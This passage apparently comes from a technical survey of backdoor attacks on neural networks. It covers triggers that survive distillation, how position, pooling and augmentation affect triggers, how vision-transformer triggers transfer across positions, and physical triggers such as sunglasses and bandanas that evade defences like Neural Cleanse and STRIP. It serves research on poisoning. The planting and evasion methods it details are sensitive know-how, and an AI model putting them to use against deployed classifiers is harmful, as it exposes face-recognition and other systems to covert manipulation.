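Someone who publishes weights starts with the same control, but the backdoor must survive any further training by the next user, as in the attack by Yun and colleagues.

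### Whether later training on clean data removes the backdoor

Knowledge distillation reuses a model by training a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the existing one, the teacher. If the user shows the teacher only clean images, the student never sees how the teacher responds to the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. A BadNets patch succeeded on 99.1% of images with the teacher and 0.11% with the student, about the rate of random guessing. Blended overlays, reflections and warps also succeeded on less than 1% of images with the student.

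In October 2026 Lee and colleagues published a backdoor that survives distillation because its trigger already occurs in clean images. In one version, the attacker searches the 4 by 4 patches in the bottom-right corners of the images for a common appearance, which might be plain white. The attacker picks the patch p* whose nearest 5% of other corner patches lie within the smallest distance, then changes the labels of the images in that 5% to the target label without altering their pixels. Pasting p* into the bottom-right corner of any image later activates the backdoor.

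Clean images with similar corners also appear during distillation, so the student trains on the target label the teacher gives them. The attack succeeded 99.95% of the time on the teacher and 96.2% on the student. A version that uses an image's broad patterns of light and dark instead of its corner reached 96.7% on the student. The corner version still reached 88.4% on a student that had a quite different design and was trained with heavy augmentation.

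Making the backdoor persist lowered the teacher's accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 73.1% with the corner version, which relabels 5% of images, and to 74.6% with the other version, which relabels 3%. If the backdoor made the network misclassify those same shares of ordinary images, its accuracy would be 72.9% and 74.4%, close to what Lee and colleagues measured. The backdoor therefore probably activates by accident on about one ordinary image in 20 or 30.

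Distillation also fails to pass on the backdoor if the images used leave out the target class. The corner version succeeded 94.7% of the time when the researchers distilled on 50 classes that included the target, but never when the target class was missing.

Fine-tuning, which continues to train the original network on clean data, removes some backdoors but not others, so a user cannot assume that it has worked. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned with 1% of the clean data. On ResNet50, this cut the attack success rate to 0% for warps, 0.7% for the BadNets patch and 35.2% for the new corner trigger. The rate was still 92.3% for reflections, 99.8% for the light-and-dark version of the corner trigger and 99.9% for overlays. On the smaller ResNet18, the success rate of the light-and-dark version fell to 3.0%, but clean accuracy also dropped from 68.2% to 54.7%.

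### How crops and flips move the trigger

Augmentation can disrupt a static trigger while the network is learning it. A common procedure for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border around each image, making it 40 by 40, and then cuts out a random 32 by 32 square. The square can start at any of nine rows and any of nine columns, so there are 81 possible crops. The procedure also flips half of the images left to right.

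A 3 by 3 patch flush with the bottom-right corner occupies rows 33 to 35 after padding, counting from zero. A crop that starts at row r covers rows r to r + 31, so it includes the patch's full height only if r is between 4 and 8. That is five of the nine starting rows, and the same holds for columns. The patch therefore stays whole in 5 × 5 = 25 of the 81 crops, or 31%. Another 24 crops cut off part of it, and the remaining 32 remove it entirely.

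Even when cropping leaves the patch whole, the patch usually moves. The 25 crops that preserve it each put it in a different position, up to 4 pixels from the corner in each direction, and flips add 25 mirrored positions on the left. Only one of the 162 equally likely combinations of crop and flip leaves the patch in its original place. If 75 images carry the trigger, about 23 show a whole patch in a given epoch, and on average fewer than one shows it where the attacker put it.

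Augmentation makes the trigger harder to learn, but it also varies where the trigger appears in the training images. If augmentation removes the patch, the image no longer helps the network learn the trigger, whether it is a cat labelled "bird" (a dirty-label example) or a bird labelled "bird" (a clean-label example).

Tsipras and colleagues tested their clean-label attack with and without data augmentation, which consisted of random flips and crops of 2 pixels. Without augmentation, the attack worked about equally well whether the patch was in one corner or all four. With augmentation, the one-corner trigger became "essentially ineffective".

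Their solution was the four-corner trigger, which repeats the pattern in every corner and mirrors it so that a flip leaves the arrangement unchanged. Under the 4-pixel procedure, a crop can cut into the top or bottom patches but not both, and into the left or right patches but not both, so at least one patch always stays whole. Of the 81 possible crops, 64 contain one whole patch, 16 contain two and one contains all four.

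In a test with "frog" as the target label, augmentation improved the four-corner attack. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture that varied images are harder to classify, so the network relies more on the trigger. The design still assumes a placement, because the attacker stamps all four corners of the image when activating the backdoor, but cropping during training cannot easily remove the trigger.

Flips may also let a trigger work in a corner where the attacker never put it. Wu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a patch in one corner and tested them with it in another. A patch in the top-right corner could activate a backdoor trained with the patch in the top-left corner, but a patch in either bottom corner could not. Left-right flips would produce this pattern because they move a patch across the image but not up or down. The pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset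 with 100 classes, so flips may not be the whole explanation.

### Fixed and random placement

An attacker who wants the trigger to work anywhere in an image can place it at random in the training images, but the network then sees fewer examples of it at each position. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) reports that fixed placement works better at low poisoning rates and random placement at high ones, citing an earlier experiment in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021).

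Carlini and Terzis poisoned CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gives similar embeddings to images with similar content. They used a dataset of 3 million captioned images and added a 16 by 16 patch to the poisoned ones, either in the top-left corner or at a random place. For each placement, they trained eight models at each of five poisoning rates, from 0.0025% to 0.05%. They measured the effect with the backdoor z-score, which is how much more similar two images' embeddings become when both images carry the patch, relative to the normal variation between images.

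With 75 poisoned images, or 0.0025% of the set, fixed placement gave a z-score of 2.5 when the test patches were in the same corner, while random placement gave almost zero. Random placement overtook fixed placement at about 300 poisoned images, or 0.01%. Beyond that, more images helped fixed placement only slightly, while random placement became far more effective and worked equally well wherever the test patch was.

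The 0.01% threshold may not apply to other datasets. In a separate test with fixed placement, Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million images. If random placement behaves similarly, the number of poisoned images matters more than their share. Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn against comparing attacks by percentage, because the same percentage can give very different success rates in datasets of different sizes.

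Walmer and colleagues then compared central and random patch placement at a poisoning rate of 1%, far above the threshold in CLIP. Their backdoor activates only when the image contains a patch and the question starts with a chosen word. With a plain coloured patch in the centre of the image, the attack succeeded 78.5% of the time, and random placement lowered that rate slightly. With a patch optimised for the model, placement made no overall difference. They had expected position to matter less in this model because it first runs an object detector, which describes an object in much the same way wherever it is.

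Fixed placement has a clearer advantage in small image classifiers. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) trained 2,160 networks on handwritten digits to classify a triggered 4 as a 5. They counted a network as usable if it was at least 95% accurate on both clean and triggered images. For one unrotated trigger at a poisoning rate of 5%, all 45 networks with fixed placement and 41 of 45 with random placement were usable. At 50%, 43 were usable with fixed placement and 6 with random placement.

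This is the opposite of the trend in CLIP, where more poisoning favoured random placement. The 95% requirement may explain the difference. The poisoning rates must be shares of the fours, because fours make up only about a tenth of the digits. At a rate of 50%, half of the fours are labelled "5", so a network that sometimes fails to detect the trigger makes mistakes on clean fours, triggered fours or both. The CLIP experiment measured only the strength of the backdoor, and its poisoning rates were too low to have much effect on ordinary images.

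*BFClass* (2021) found that a trigger word in text needed almost twice the poisoning rate to succeed more than 90% of the time when it appeared at random positions instead of a fixed one.

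## Why a network responds to a trigger in one position and not another

When every poisoned image has the trigger in the same place, a network can learn to detect the pattern anywhere or only in that place, because either approach predicts the target label equally well. In 2020 Li and colleagues tested which happens by training two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 with a 3 by 3 pixel patch in the bottom-right corner, then moving the patch in the test images only. The attack success rate was 100% with the patch in its original position, but below 50% when the patch was moved 2 or 3 pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width.

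### Moving a patch and recolouring it

Li and colleagues also kept the patch in its corner and changed its colours. Its pixels were either black (0) or grey (128). Darkening the grey pixels made the attack succeed far less often, but brightening them had no effect. A detector that adds up the brightness of those pixels and responds above some threshold would behave this way, since brighter pixels only raise the total.

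Other changes in appearance had little effect on the attack. In separate tests on ResNet-34, with a black-and-white version of the patch, Li and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels. Accuracy on images without the patch dropped to 36.4%, but the attack still succeeded every time. Random changes in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation didn't reduce its success either. As long as the patch was in its usual corner, the network responded to it even when noise made the network misclassify most other images.

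The training setup probably made the networks unusually sensitive to position. A quarter of the training images carried the trigger, and the researchers padded and cropped the images before stamping them, so augmentation moved the birds and cars but never the patch. An attacker who only contributes data can't add the trigger after augmentation. The victim's cropping would move the patch too, so the resulting backdoor would probably tolerate a shift of 2 or 3 pixels better. Li and colleagues removed most of the sensitivity by transforming the triggered images during training.

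They also traced which internal channels contributed most to the network's decision on each image. When they shrank a triggered image slightly and padded it back to full size, which moves the patch, these channels closely matched those for the same image without a trigger. This suggests the network doesn't detect the moved patch at all. If it detected the patch but gave more weight to the rest of the image, some trace of the patch should have appeared in the channels.

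### From a feature map to a decision

VGG-19 and ResNet-34 are convolutional networks. Their basic operation slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each stop, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For a single row of pixels, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, write this as

y[t] = Σⱼ f[j] x[t − j]

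Here x is the row of pixels, f is the filter and y is the output, or feature map. The filter has the same weights at every position, so moving a pattern moves the response by the same distance without changing it. If the rest of the network did not depend on where the response was, a trigger would work anywhere.

Many networks are sensitive to a trigger's position. Older designs flatten the final feature maps into one long list and feed it to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every entry. Many newer designs instead use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average.

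Suppose that one filter outputs 8 where it meets the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and that its feature map has 4 × 4 = 16 cells. In every poisoned training image, the 8 is in cell 16, at the bottom right. A flattening network computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₆h₁₆

where h is the value in each cell and w is its weight. Training changes each weight in proportion to the value it multiplies. Only h₁₆ is ever different from zero, so only w₁₆ changes. If it ends up at 1 and the others are 0, a trigger in cell 16 scores 8 and a trigger in cell 15 scores 0. The filter has detected the trigger in both cases, but the second response meets a weight that never learned anything.

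Global average pooling gives 8/16 = 0.5 wherever the trigger is. This removes the dependence on position but dilutes the signal. On an 8 by 8 feature map, the same trigger would average only 0.125. A larger weight can scale 0.5 back up to 8, but it scales up everything else too. If a clean image contains eight spots that faintly resemble the trigger, each with a response of 1, its average is also 0.5, and the network can't use this filter alone to tell the two images apart. Global max pooling avoids this problem by keeping the largest value instead of the average.

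| Image | Flattened score | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in cell 16, as in training | 8 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Trigger in cell 15 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| No trigger, eight weak matches | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Flattening can't explain why the patch failed in the tests by Li and colleagues. ResNet-34 uses global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions. VGG-19 has fully connected layers, but it halves the width and height of its feature maps five times before them, so a 32 by 32 image is reduced to a single cell, with no separate positions to weight differently. Information about position must enter these networks earlier.

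### How padding reveals position

One source of position dependence is the edge of the image. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the image, and networks usually fill the missing area with zeros. Kayhan and van Gemert show that this padding causes some positions to be processed differently from others.

For example, a filter might copy each pixel in a row of five one cell to the right. If only the first pixel is bright, with a value of 1, the output is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If only the last pixel is bright, the output is all zeros, because its copy would land in a sixth cell, which doesn't exist. The maximum is 1 and the average is 0.2 in the first case, while both are 0 in the second. Pooling cannot remove this difference because the second response is lost before pooling.

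Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with just one 5 by 5 filter, followed by global max pooling, to decide whether a patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image. It was always right. In deeper networks, each cell draws on a wider area of the image, so the influence of the edges spreads inwards. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart after the researchers surrounded the image with a black border 128 pixels wide, whereas no pixel in a 224 by 224 photograph is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

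Another of their experiments resembles the case of a static trigger. Each image contained a red block and a green block, and the task was to say which was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top, and pairs with green on the left were always near the bottom, so a network could solve the task by colour order, by height or by both. With ordinary zero padding, a four-layer network scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement but only 8.4% when the researchers swapped the heights. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the network was relying mostly on height. When they widened the padding so that every filter weight passed over every pixel, the network scored 89.7% on both tests.

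Position information survives global average pooling, as Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They placed CIFAR-10 images in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18, with global average pooling as the last step, to identify the cell. It was right every time, even on a 7 by 7 grid. Averaging removes position within each feature map, but different maps can respond to objects in different parts of the image, so the pattern of high and low averages can indicate where the object is.

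To check this, Islam and colleagues shuffled the order of the averages before the final layer of a similar network. With the order shuffled, the network's accuracy at naming the cell on the 7 by 7 grid was only 21.4%. A network trained to recognise the object in the image lost much less accuracy, falling from 82.1% to 69.9%. A backdoored ResNet-34 could therefore contain a late filter that responds to a patch only in the bottom-right corner, and averaging that filter's output would not make it respond to the patch anywhere else.

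### How stride disturbs small shifts

Convolutional networks also progressively shrink their feature maps, usually by keeping only every second cell (a stride of 2). A one-pixel shift can then change the values in the map as well as their position.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, traces the problem to this subsampling step. If the network keeps the larger value of each successive pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the result is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted by one place, to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average has gone from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling at the end of the network wouldn't undo the change. Zhang proposes blurring the values slightly before discarding half of them, which gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the first row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the second. These results still differ cell by cell, but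 both average 0.75.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows that, in general, pooling over the cells that remain after downsampling gives the same result for a shifted input if the network keeps at least two cells per cycle of the finest detail in the feature map. A small patch with sharp edges has a lot of fine detail, so it easily breaks this condition. In a network that halves its maps three times, only shifts by a multiple of 8 pixels line up with the cells it keeps, so a shift of 2 or 3 pixels does not.

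*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this defect arises whenever a network keeps cells in the same positions regardless of the input. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) instead choose which cells to keep based on their values. Their networks gave shifted and unshifted images the same label 100% of the time, even before training.

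Padding and stride let a network depend on position but don't force it to. Islam and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 test images by up to 8 pixels, and an ordinary ResNet-18 gave the same label 90.8% of the time. A similar network in the experiment by Li and colleagues usually stopped responding to the trigger when it was moved 2 or 3 pixels. The training data is the most likely reason for the difference. Birds appear all over the frame, so a network that recognised them in only one place would make many errors in training, whereas the trigger patch was always in the same corner, so a detector could be tied to that corner without making any errors.

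### Pooling in speech, text and image networks

In 2022 Koffas and colleagues tested whether global average pooling would let a trigger work at positions where it had not appeared during training. They trained each network in two versions, one with pooling and one that in most cases flattened its feature maps. They put the trigger at one of three positions during training and at each of the three during testing, and ran every experiment ten times.

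For speech, the trigger was a 7 kHz tone lasting 0.15 seconds, placed at the beginning, middle or end of a recording of a single word. The larger of their two speech networks behaved as expected from the example with 16 cells. The flattening version responded only when the tone was in the same position as in training. The pooling version responded to the tone in all three positions, wherever it had been in training. Replacing flattening with pooling also halved the number of weights and slightly raised clean accuracy.

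Pooling had a drawback in the smaller network, where it cut the number of weights from 321,962 to 25,962. With 30 words to distinguish, the pooled network never learned the backdoor, even when the tone was in its training position. With ten words, pooling generally made the tone more effective at new positions but less effective at the original one. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to capacity, since a network with so few weights can't learn much from a few poisoned examples.

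Their tests on film reviews fit the dilution argument. In a network that kept only the strongest response of each filter, much like global max pooling, a five-word trigger phrase worked equally well at the beginning, middle or end of a review. In a network that averaged the responses, the phrase also worked about equally well in every position, but at most 65% of the time. When the researchers kept training this second network after it had stopped improving on held-out data, so that it memorised more of its training examples, the success rate rose to as much as 85%.

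The image trigger was an 8 by 8 square of random colours in the upper-left corner, lower-right corner or middle of CIFAR-10 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time when the trigger was in the same position in training and testing. When the positions differed, pooling raised the success rate slightly in three cases, but to no more than 33%, and poisoning many more images barely helped.

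The findings of Islam and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers of an image network encode position in which feature maps are active, so averaging within each map can't remove it. This may explain the difference better than the account of Koffas and colleagues, who attribute it to depth. They write that a deeper network's filters have already discarded spatial information by the time it reaches its pooling layer. That is hard to accept as stated, because if no information about position were left, the trigger should work everywhere.

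The triggers also differ. A steady tone has almost the same effect on every frame it covers. About 13 of the network's overlapping frames lie wholly inside a 0.15-second tone, and delaying the tone by one frame leaves 12 of them unchanged. The tone can also move only in time, whereas a square of random colours can move both across and down, and its pattern doesn't repeat. Since the network, the trigger and the kind of data all changed between the speech and image tests, the results can't show which mattered most.

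### Where a trigger is easiest to learn

Abad and colleagues always tested the trigger in the same position as in training, so their results measure the position effect and not mismatch.

Researchers trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks using a square patch placed in the middle or one of the four corners of the image. The patch was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width. The networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet, and in most cases the researchers retrained little more than the last layer. They also enlarged the images, so a CIFAR-10 picture was 128 pixels wide and its patch was about 5 to 10 pixels wide.

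On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches worked about equally well in all four corners, but small patches were much weaker in the middle. Patches in the middle that were narrower than 8% of the image width succeeded only about 10% of the time on every network except AlexNet, which is about what a network without a backdoor would score on the same measure. At 8%, position made almost no difference.

TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, gave the opposite result. Patches in the middle worked, but patches in the corners usually had a success rate of about 0%. The most successful corner patch, a large green one, worked about 40% of the time.

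Abad and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the images contain. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, the subject is usually in the middle, so a central patch covers or competes with the most informative part. They say the subjects of TinyImageNet photographs are generally not centred. That would explain why a central patch does no worse than a corner patch, but not why corner patches fail almost completely.

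Dilution may partly explain why a trigger's position matters. ResNet-152 shrinks its input by a factor of 32, so a 128-pixel CIFAR-10 image becomes a 4 by 4 feature map and a 224-pixel TinyImageNet image becomes a 7 by 7 one. The network then averages the cells, so a response in a single corner cell is one of 16 values for CIFAR-10 and one of 49 for TinyImageNet. A patch in the middle can affect more cells because more of them draw on that part of the image. The experiments did not test this explanation.

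The contrast between the patch and its background also matters. Black patches did badly in the corners of MNIST images, which are already black, while white ones worked. Abad and colleagues take the variation between positions as a sign that convolutional networks use absolute location, and cite Kayhan and van Gemert. Their experiment can't establish this, because even a network that ignored location entirely would learn a patch less easily if it were black on a black background or overlapped the digit.

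### Vision transformers

A vision transformer handles position differently. It cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each one into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 by 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network uses the same weights to convert every patch, so a token alone doesn't indicate where its patch came from. The network therefore adds a position code to each token, using a different list of numbers for each of the 196 places.

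Suppose that an attacker adds a trigger t that fills exactly one patch. If E stands for the conversion weights, xᵢ for the pixels of patch i and cᵢ for its position code, the token is

zᵢ = E(xᵢ + t) + cᵢ = (Exᵢ + cᵢ) + Et

A vision transformer that splits an image into 196 patches uses the same linear map, E, to turn each patch into a token. Adding a trigger t to a patch therefore adds Et to the token that the clean image would have had. Et is the same for all 196 patches, as long as the trigger sits at the same place within the patch. In a convolutional network, an equal response at every position isn't guaranteed, because the image's edges and the network's stride alter the response.

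The tokens then exchange information through self-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are the rows of Q, K and V. The length of a query or key is d. The more closely one token's query matches another's key, the more of the second token's value the first receives. The softmax function turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. Any patch can therefore influence any other in a single step, however far apart they are. But the position codes feed into the queries and keys, so the network can still learn to respond to a trigger only in certain places.

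In *PASTA* (April 2026), Liu, Qiao and colleagues measured how well a trigger learned at one patch works at others. They moved the trigger to every possible position and averaged the success rates. On a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a 3 by 3 trigger averaged about 10% over its 900 positions. The success rate was high at the training position but fell sharply within a few pixels of it. The positions tested included shifts of 8 and 16 pixels, so the stride alone can't explain the failure.

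On a vision transformer, a trigger that replaced the central patch during training had an average success rate of 99.30% across all 196 patch positions. A fainter trigger, which the researchers added to the pixels instead of replacing them, averaged 79.76%. When they increased the fainter trigger's strength (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) from 0.5 to 4, its average rose from 67.01% to 98.89%.

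The training position mattered too. Triggers learned in the centre worked much worse in the four corner patches than elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues trained the faint trigger in the top-left patch, it worked well only in the top row and the left column. They attribute the spread from patch to patch to self-attention, but this pattern suggests that position codes also contribute. The codes that vision transformers learn tend to be most similar for patches in the same row or column, so a trigger in one of those patches produces a token close to the one from training.

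These tests moved the trigger only in whole patches, 16 pixels at a time. If the trigger moved 8 pixels to the right, half of it would be in one patch and half in the next. The model would then apply different conversion weights to each half than it did in training, so the equation above would no longer hold. A sticker on a real object would rarely line up with the grid, so the high averages don't show that a trigger would still work after an arbitrary shift.

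Liu and colleagues then trained the faint trigger at two locations, placing it at one or the other in each poisoned image. With three pairs of patches away from the corners, the average rose from 79.76% to roughly 90%. With two opposite corners, it was 68.82%, lower than for the central patch alone. A second location therefore helps only if the trigger spreads well from the chosen patches.

The full attack uses nine locations, five in the inner part of the image and four at the corners. Because corners help little, sampling gives the four together the same share of poisoned images as each inner location. The attacker also controls training and adjusts the trigger and the network in turn. The loss combines the usual clean and backdoor tasks with penalties for visible changes and for any shift in the network's attention. Across four datasets, the trigger's average success rate over all patches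 was 99.13%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 77.34% to 73.38%.

The trigger's position still mattered in a larger convolutional network. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with a trigger in the top-left corner, and the trigger worked only close to that corner. The average success rate was 5.04% for a 3 by 3 trigger and 7.52% for a 9 by 9 one.

Even in a transformer, a trigger can depend on its position. In the same paper, an ordinary BadNets patch of 16 by 16 pixels succeeded at least 97% of the time in its training position on all four datasets. Averaged over all patch positions, its success rate was 14.54% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected by chance, and 1.17% on ImageNet. These results are hard to reconcile with the 99.30% average for the random pattern, which also replaced a whole patch. If the BadNets patch was in a corner during training, as it usually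 is, the poor transfer from corners to other positions would explain much of the difference.

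## Physical objects and image triggers trained to work in many positions

An attacker who wears glasses or leaves a mug on a table as a trigger chooses the object but not its pixels in the image. Those pixels depend on the camera's distance and angle, the light, and how software crops the picture before it reaches the network.

Suppose a camera takes images 640 pixels wide, and an object w metres wide and d metres away spans 600w/d pixels. Glasses 15 cm wide span 90 pixels at one metre and 45 at two. If the wearer stands one metre away and moves 10 cm to the side, the glasses move 60 pixels, or 3 pixels after software shrinks the image to 32 by 32. In the test by Li and colleagues, a shift of that size made the corner patch fail more than half the time. Turning the head by 60 degrees roughly halves the apparent width of the glasses, and dim light darkens their pixels.

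Face-recognition software usually corrects for part of this movement by cropping and scaling the picture around the face, much as Gu and colleagues' network did with road signs. The glasses then have to stay in the same place on the face, which is much easier than keeping them in the same place in the frame.

### Glasses photographed from five angles

Chen and colleagues first digitally pasted a medium-sized pair of purple sunglasses onto 57 training faces, which gave a success rate of about 90%. They then bought real sunglasses and reading glasses and took 50 photographs of five friends, each wearing both pairs in turn, from five angles.

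For each test, they left one person out. The poisoned training images were the 20 photographs of the other four people, plus up to 180 faces with a faint digital copy of the glasses. They then tested the network on the five photographs of the remaining person, whose face was not in the training data. They counted the attack as successful only if the network gave the target label with a confidence above 85%.

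With sunglasses, two of the five people reached a 100% success rate with 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200. Reading glasses were harder, perhaps because they cover less of the face. With 80 poisoned images, at least one of each person's five photographs worked, a success rate of at least 20%. Some photographs worked even though they showed little more than the side of the glasses. Opaque digital copies in the training images worked better than faint ones.

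The results were similar on a second network, most of which had been trained on clean faces. One person wearing the reading glasses reached 100% there with only the 20 real photographs, although 200 poisoned images had not been enough on the first network. A different pair of glasses never activated the backdoor.

These tests vary the angle and the wearer, but they don't compare glasses in their usual place with glasses somewhere else. The measure is also coarse, because each person has five photographs and one photograph accounts for 20 percentage points.

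### Seven objects and three networks

Wenger and colleagues made that comparison and tested more objects. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They then retrained only the last layers of three networks that already recognised faces. A quarter of the training photographs showed the trigger and carried the target label. The table gives the attack success rate for each trigger, with clean accuracy in brackets, averaged over ten choices of target label.

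| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

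Models without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99% or 100%. Earrings were the one trigger that clearly failed. On VGG16, increasing the poisoning rate to 40% raised their success rate to only 80%, while clean accuracy fell to 75%.

The networks trained on the other six triggers in many positions, partly because the volunteers moved. The training software also flipped the photographs, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width and height, or about 22 pixels. The objects were already in the photographs, so these changes moved them along with the faces.

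The attack also worked in harder conditions. When the attacker could poison photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset, five of the six triggers still succeeded at least 85% of the time, and the sixth, white tape, succeeded 68% of the time. The bandana trigger succeeded on 95% of stills from new videos of people wearing it. Networks trained on digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to the real objects, so the attacker did not need training photographs of people wearing them.

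### Why earrings failed

The tattoos were about as small as the earrings and worked well, so size probably doesn't explain the earrings' worse results. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of each photograph influenced the network most, and found that it relied on the face even when the earrings were present. They then digitally moved the earrings to various distances from the centre of the face, trained new networks for each placement, and found that the attack succeeded less often as the earrings moved outwards.

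The same happened with other objects. On VGG16, earrings worked as a trigger 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it. The bandana's success rate fell from 98% to 72% when the researchers moved it to the neck, and the rate for sunglasses fell from 99% to 81%. Wenger and colleagues conclude that location matters more than the choice of object, because these networks are much more sensitive to the middle of the face than to its edge.

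This is a position effect, so it does not show whether a network trained on sunglasses over the eyes would respond to sunglasses hanging from a collar.

DenseNet follows the same trend only in part, although Wenger and colleagues say that the other two networks, DenseNet included, follow it. Its off-face triggers succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time, and sunglasses worked better on the neck (100%) than on the face (95%). Clean accuracy, however, fell to between 63% and 82%. Wenger and colleagues explain that such drops occur when a network can't use the trigger and instead associates the target label with facial features in the poisoned photographs. It then gives that label to clean photographs too, so some of DenseNet's apparent successes off the face would have happened without a trigger.

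The training method may also have contributed. Most of the networks' layers were trained on clean faces, where ears and necks were of little use, and the poisoned photographs could change only the last layers. A network trained from scratch might learn to recognize an earring more easily, but the experiments did not include such a network.

### Lookalikes and defences

A drawback of using everyday objects as triggers, rather than patterns of chosen pixels, is that people uninvolved in the attack also wear them. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers with 26 other accessories. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often.

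The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it, because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which taught the network that glasses alone don't indicate the target label. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Chen and colleagues' figure of zero for the wrong glasses may have a similar cause, since a dataset of 1,283 people probably includes many who wear glasses. An attacker can also make a backdoor more selective by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. With the bandana, this greatly reduced false activations but did not eliminate them.

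Four defences did poorly against the six successful triggers. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small image change that makes a model give every image the same label, flagged 60% of the models with the dot-sticker backdoor, 30% with white tape, 10% with sunglasses and none with a tattoo or bandana. Spectral Signatures looks for training examples that produce unusual activity inside the model, and it found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs. Removing them and retraining lowered attack success by less than two percentage points. Activation Clustering, which uses a similar idea, found 41% to 54%, but it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs, so it was worse than guessing. STRIP, which blends each input with clean images and checks whether the label stays the same, caught 11% to 41% of triggered photographs at a setting meant to flag 5% of clean ones.

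Wenger and colleagues attribute these failures to how natural the objects look. Photographs with and without the trigger produced similar activity inside the network, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, whereas two of the defences rely on that activity being different. Blending also hides a scarf more thoroughly than a block of bright pixels. Movement may also have contributed, but nobody tested the same objects in a fixed position.

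### Training on transformed images

A second way to prepare a trigger for the camera is to imitate the camera's changes during training. Li and colleagues apply a random transformation to each poisoned image before the network receives it. In the notation used earlier for poisoned training, the objective becomes

(1/n) E_r [ Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f_θ(T_r(x′)), y_t) ]

T_r is a transformation with random settings r, such as a flip or a change of size, and E_r is the average over all possible settings. An attack that minimises this average has to work across the range of transformations, not just on one exact image. Training on every version of every image would take too long, so Li and colleagues draw one random setting each time they use an image.

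Their transformation flips the image at random, shrinks it by up to 4 pixels and pads it back to 32 by 32 with black pixels distributed at random around the edges. On the VGG-19 network, a patch trained the ordinary way succeeded 100% of the time on unaltered images, 1.1% after a flip, 22.7% after shrinking and padding by 2 pixels, and 1.6% after shrinking and padding by 4 pixels. With transformed training, it succeeded 100% of the time in all four cases. The researchers applied the same transformations to the clean training images so that the network would not learn the black border as a new trigger.

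This training widens the range of positions but does not remove the placement assumption. Shrinking an image by 4 pixels and padding it at random can put the corner of the patch in any of five rows and five columns, or 25 places. Flipping the image adds 25 more on the left. The network trains on about 50 of the patch's 900 possible positions, all near the bottom corners. When Li and colleagues shrank the test images by more than the 4 pixels used in training, the attack's success rate dropped sharply.

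The attack also needs plenty of poisoned data. The patch appeared in 25% of the training images, and a fainter version of it in 20%. The clean-label attack poisoned only a quarter of one class, or 2.5% of the whole set. Training on transformed images lowered its success on untransformed images from 95.6% to 86.0%, but the same network reached 97.2% on images shrunk by 2 pixels. With few examples spread over many settings, the network seems to have learned the transformed trigger better than the original.

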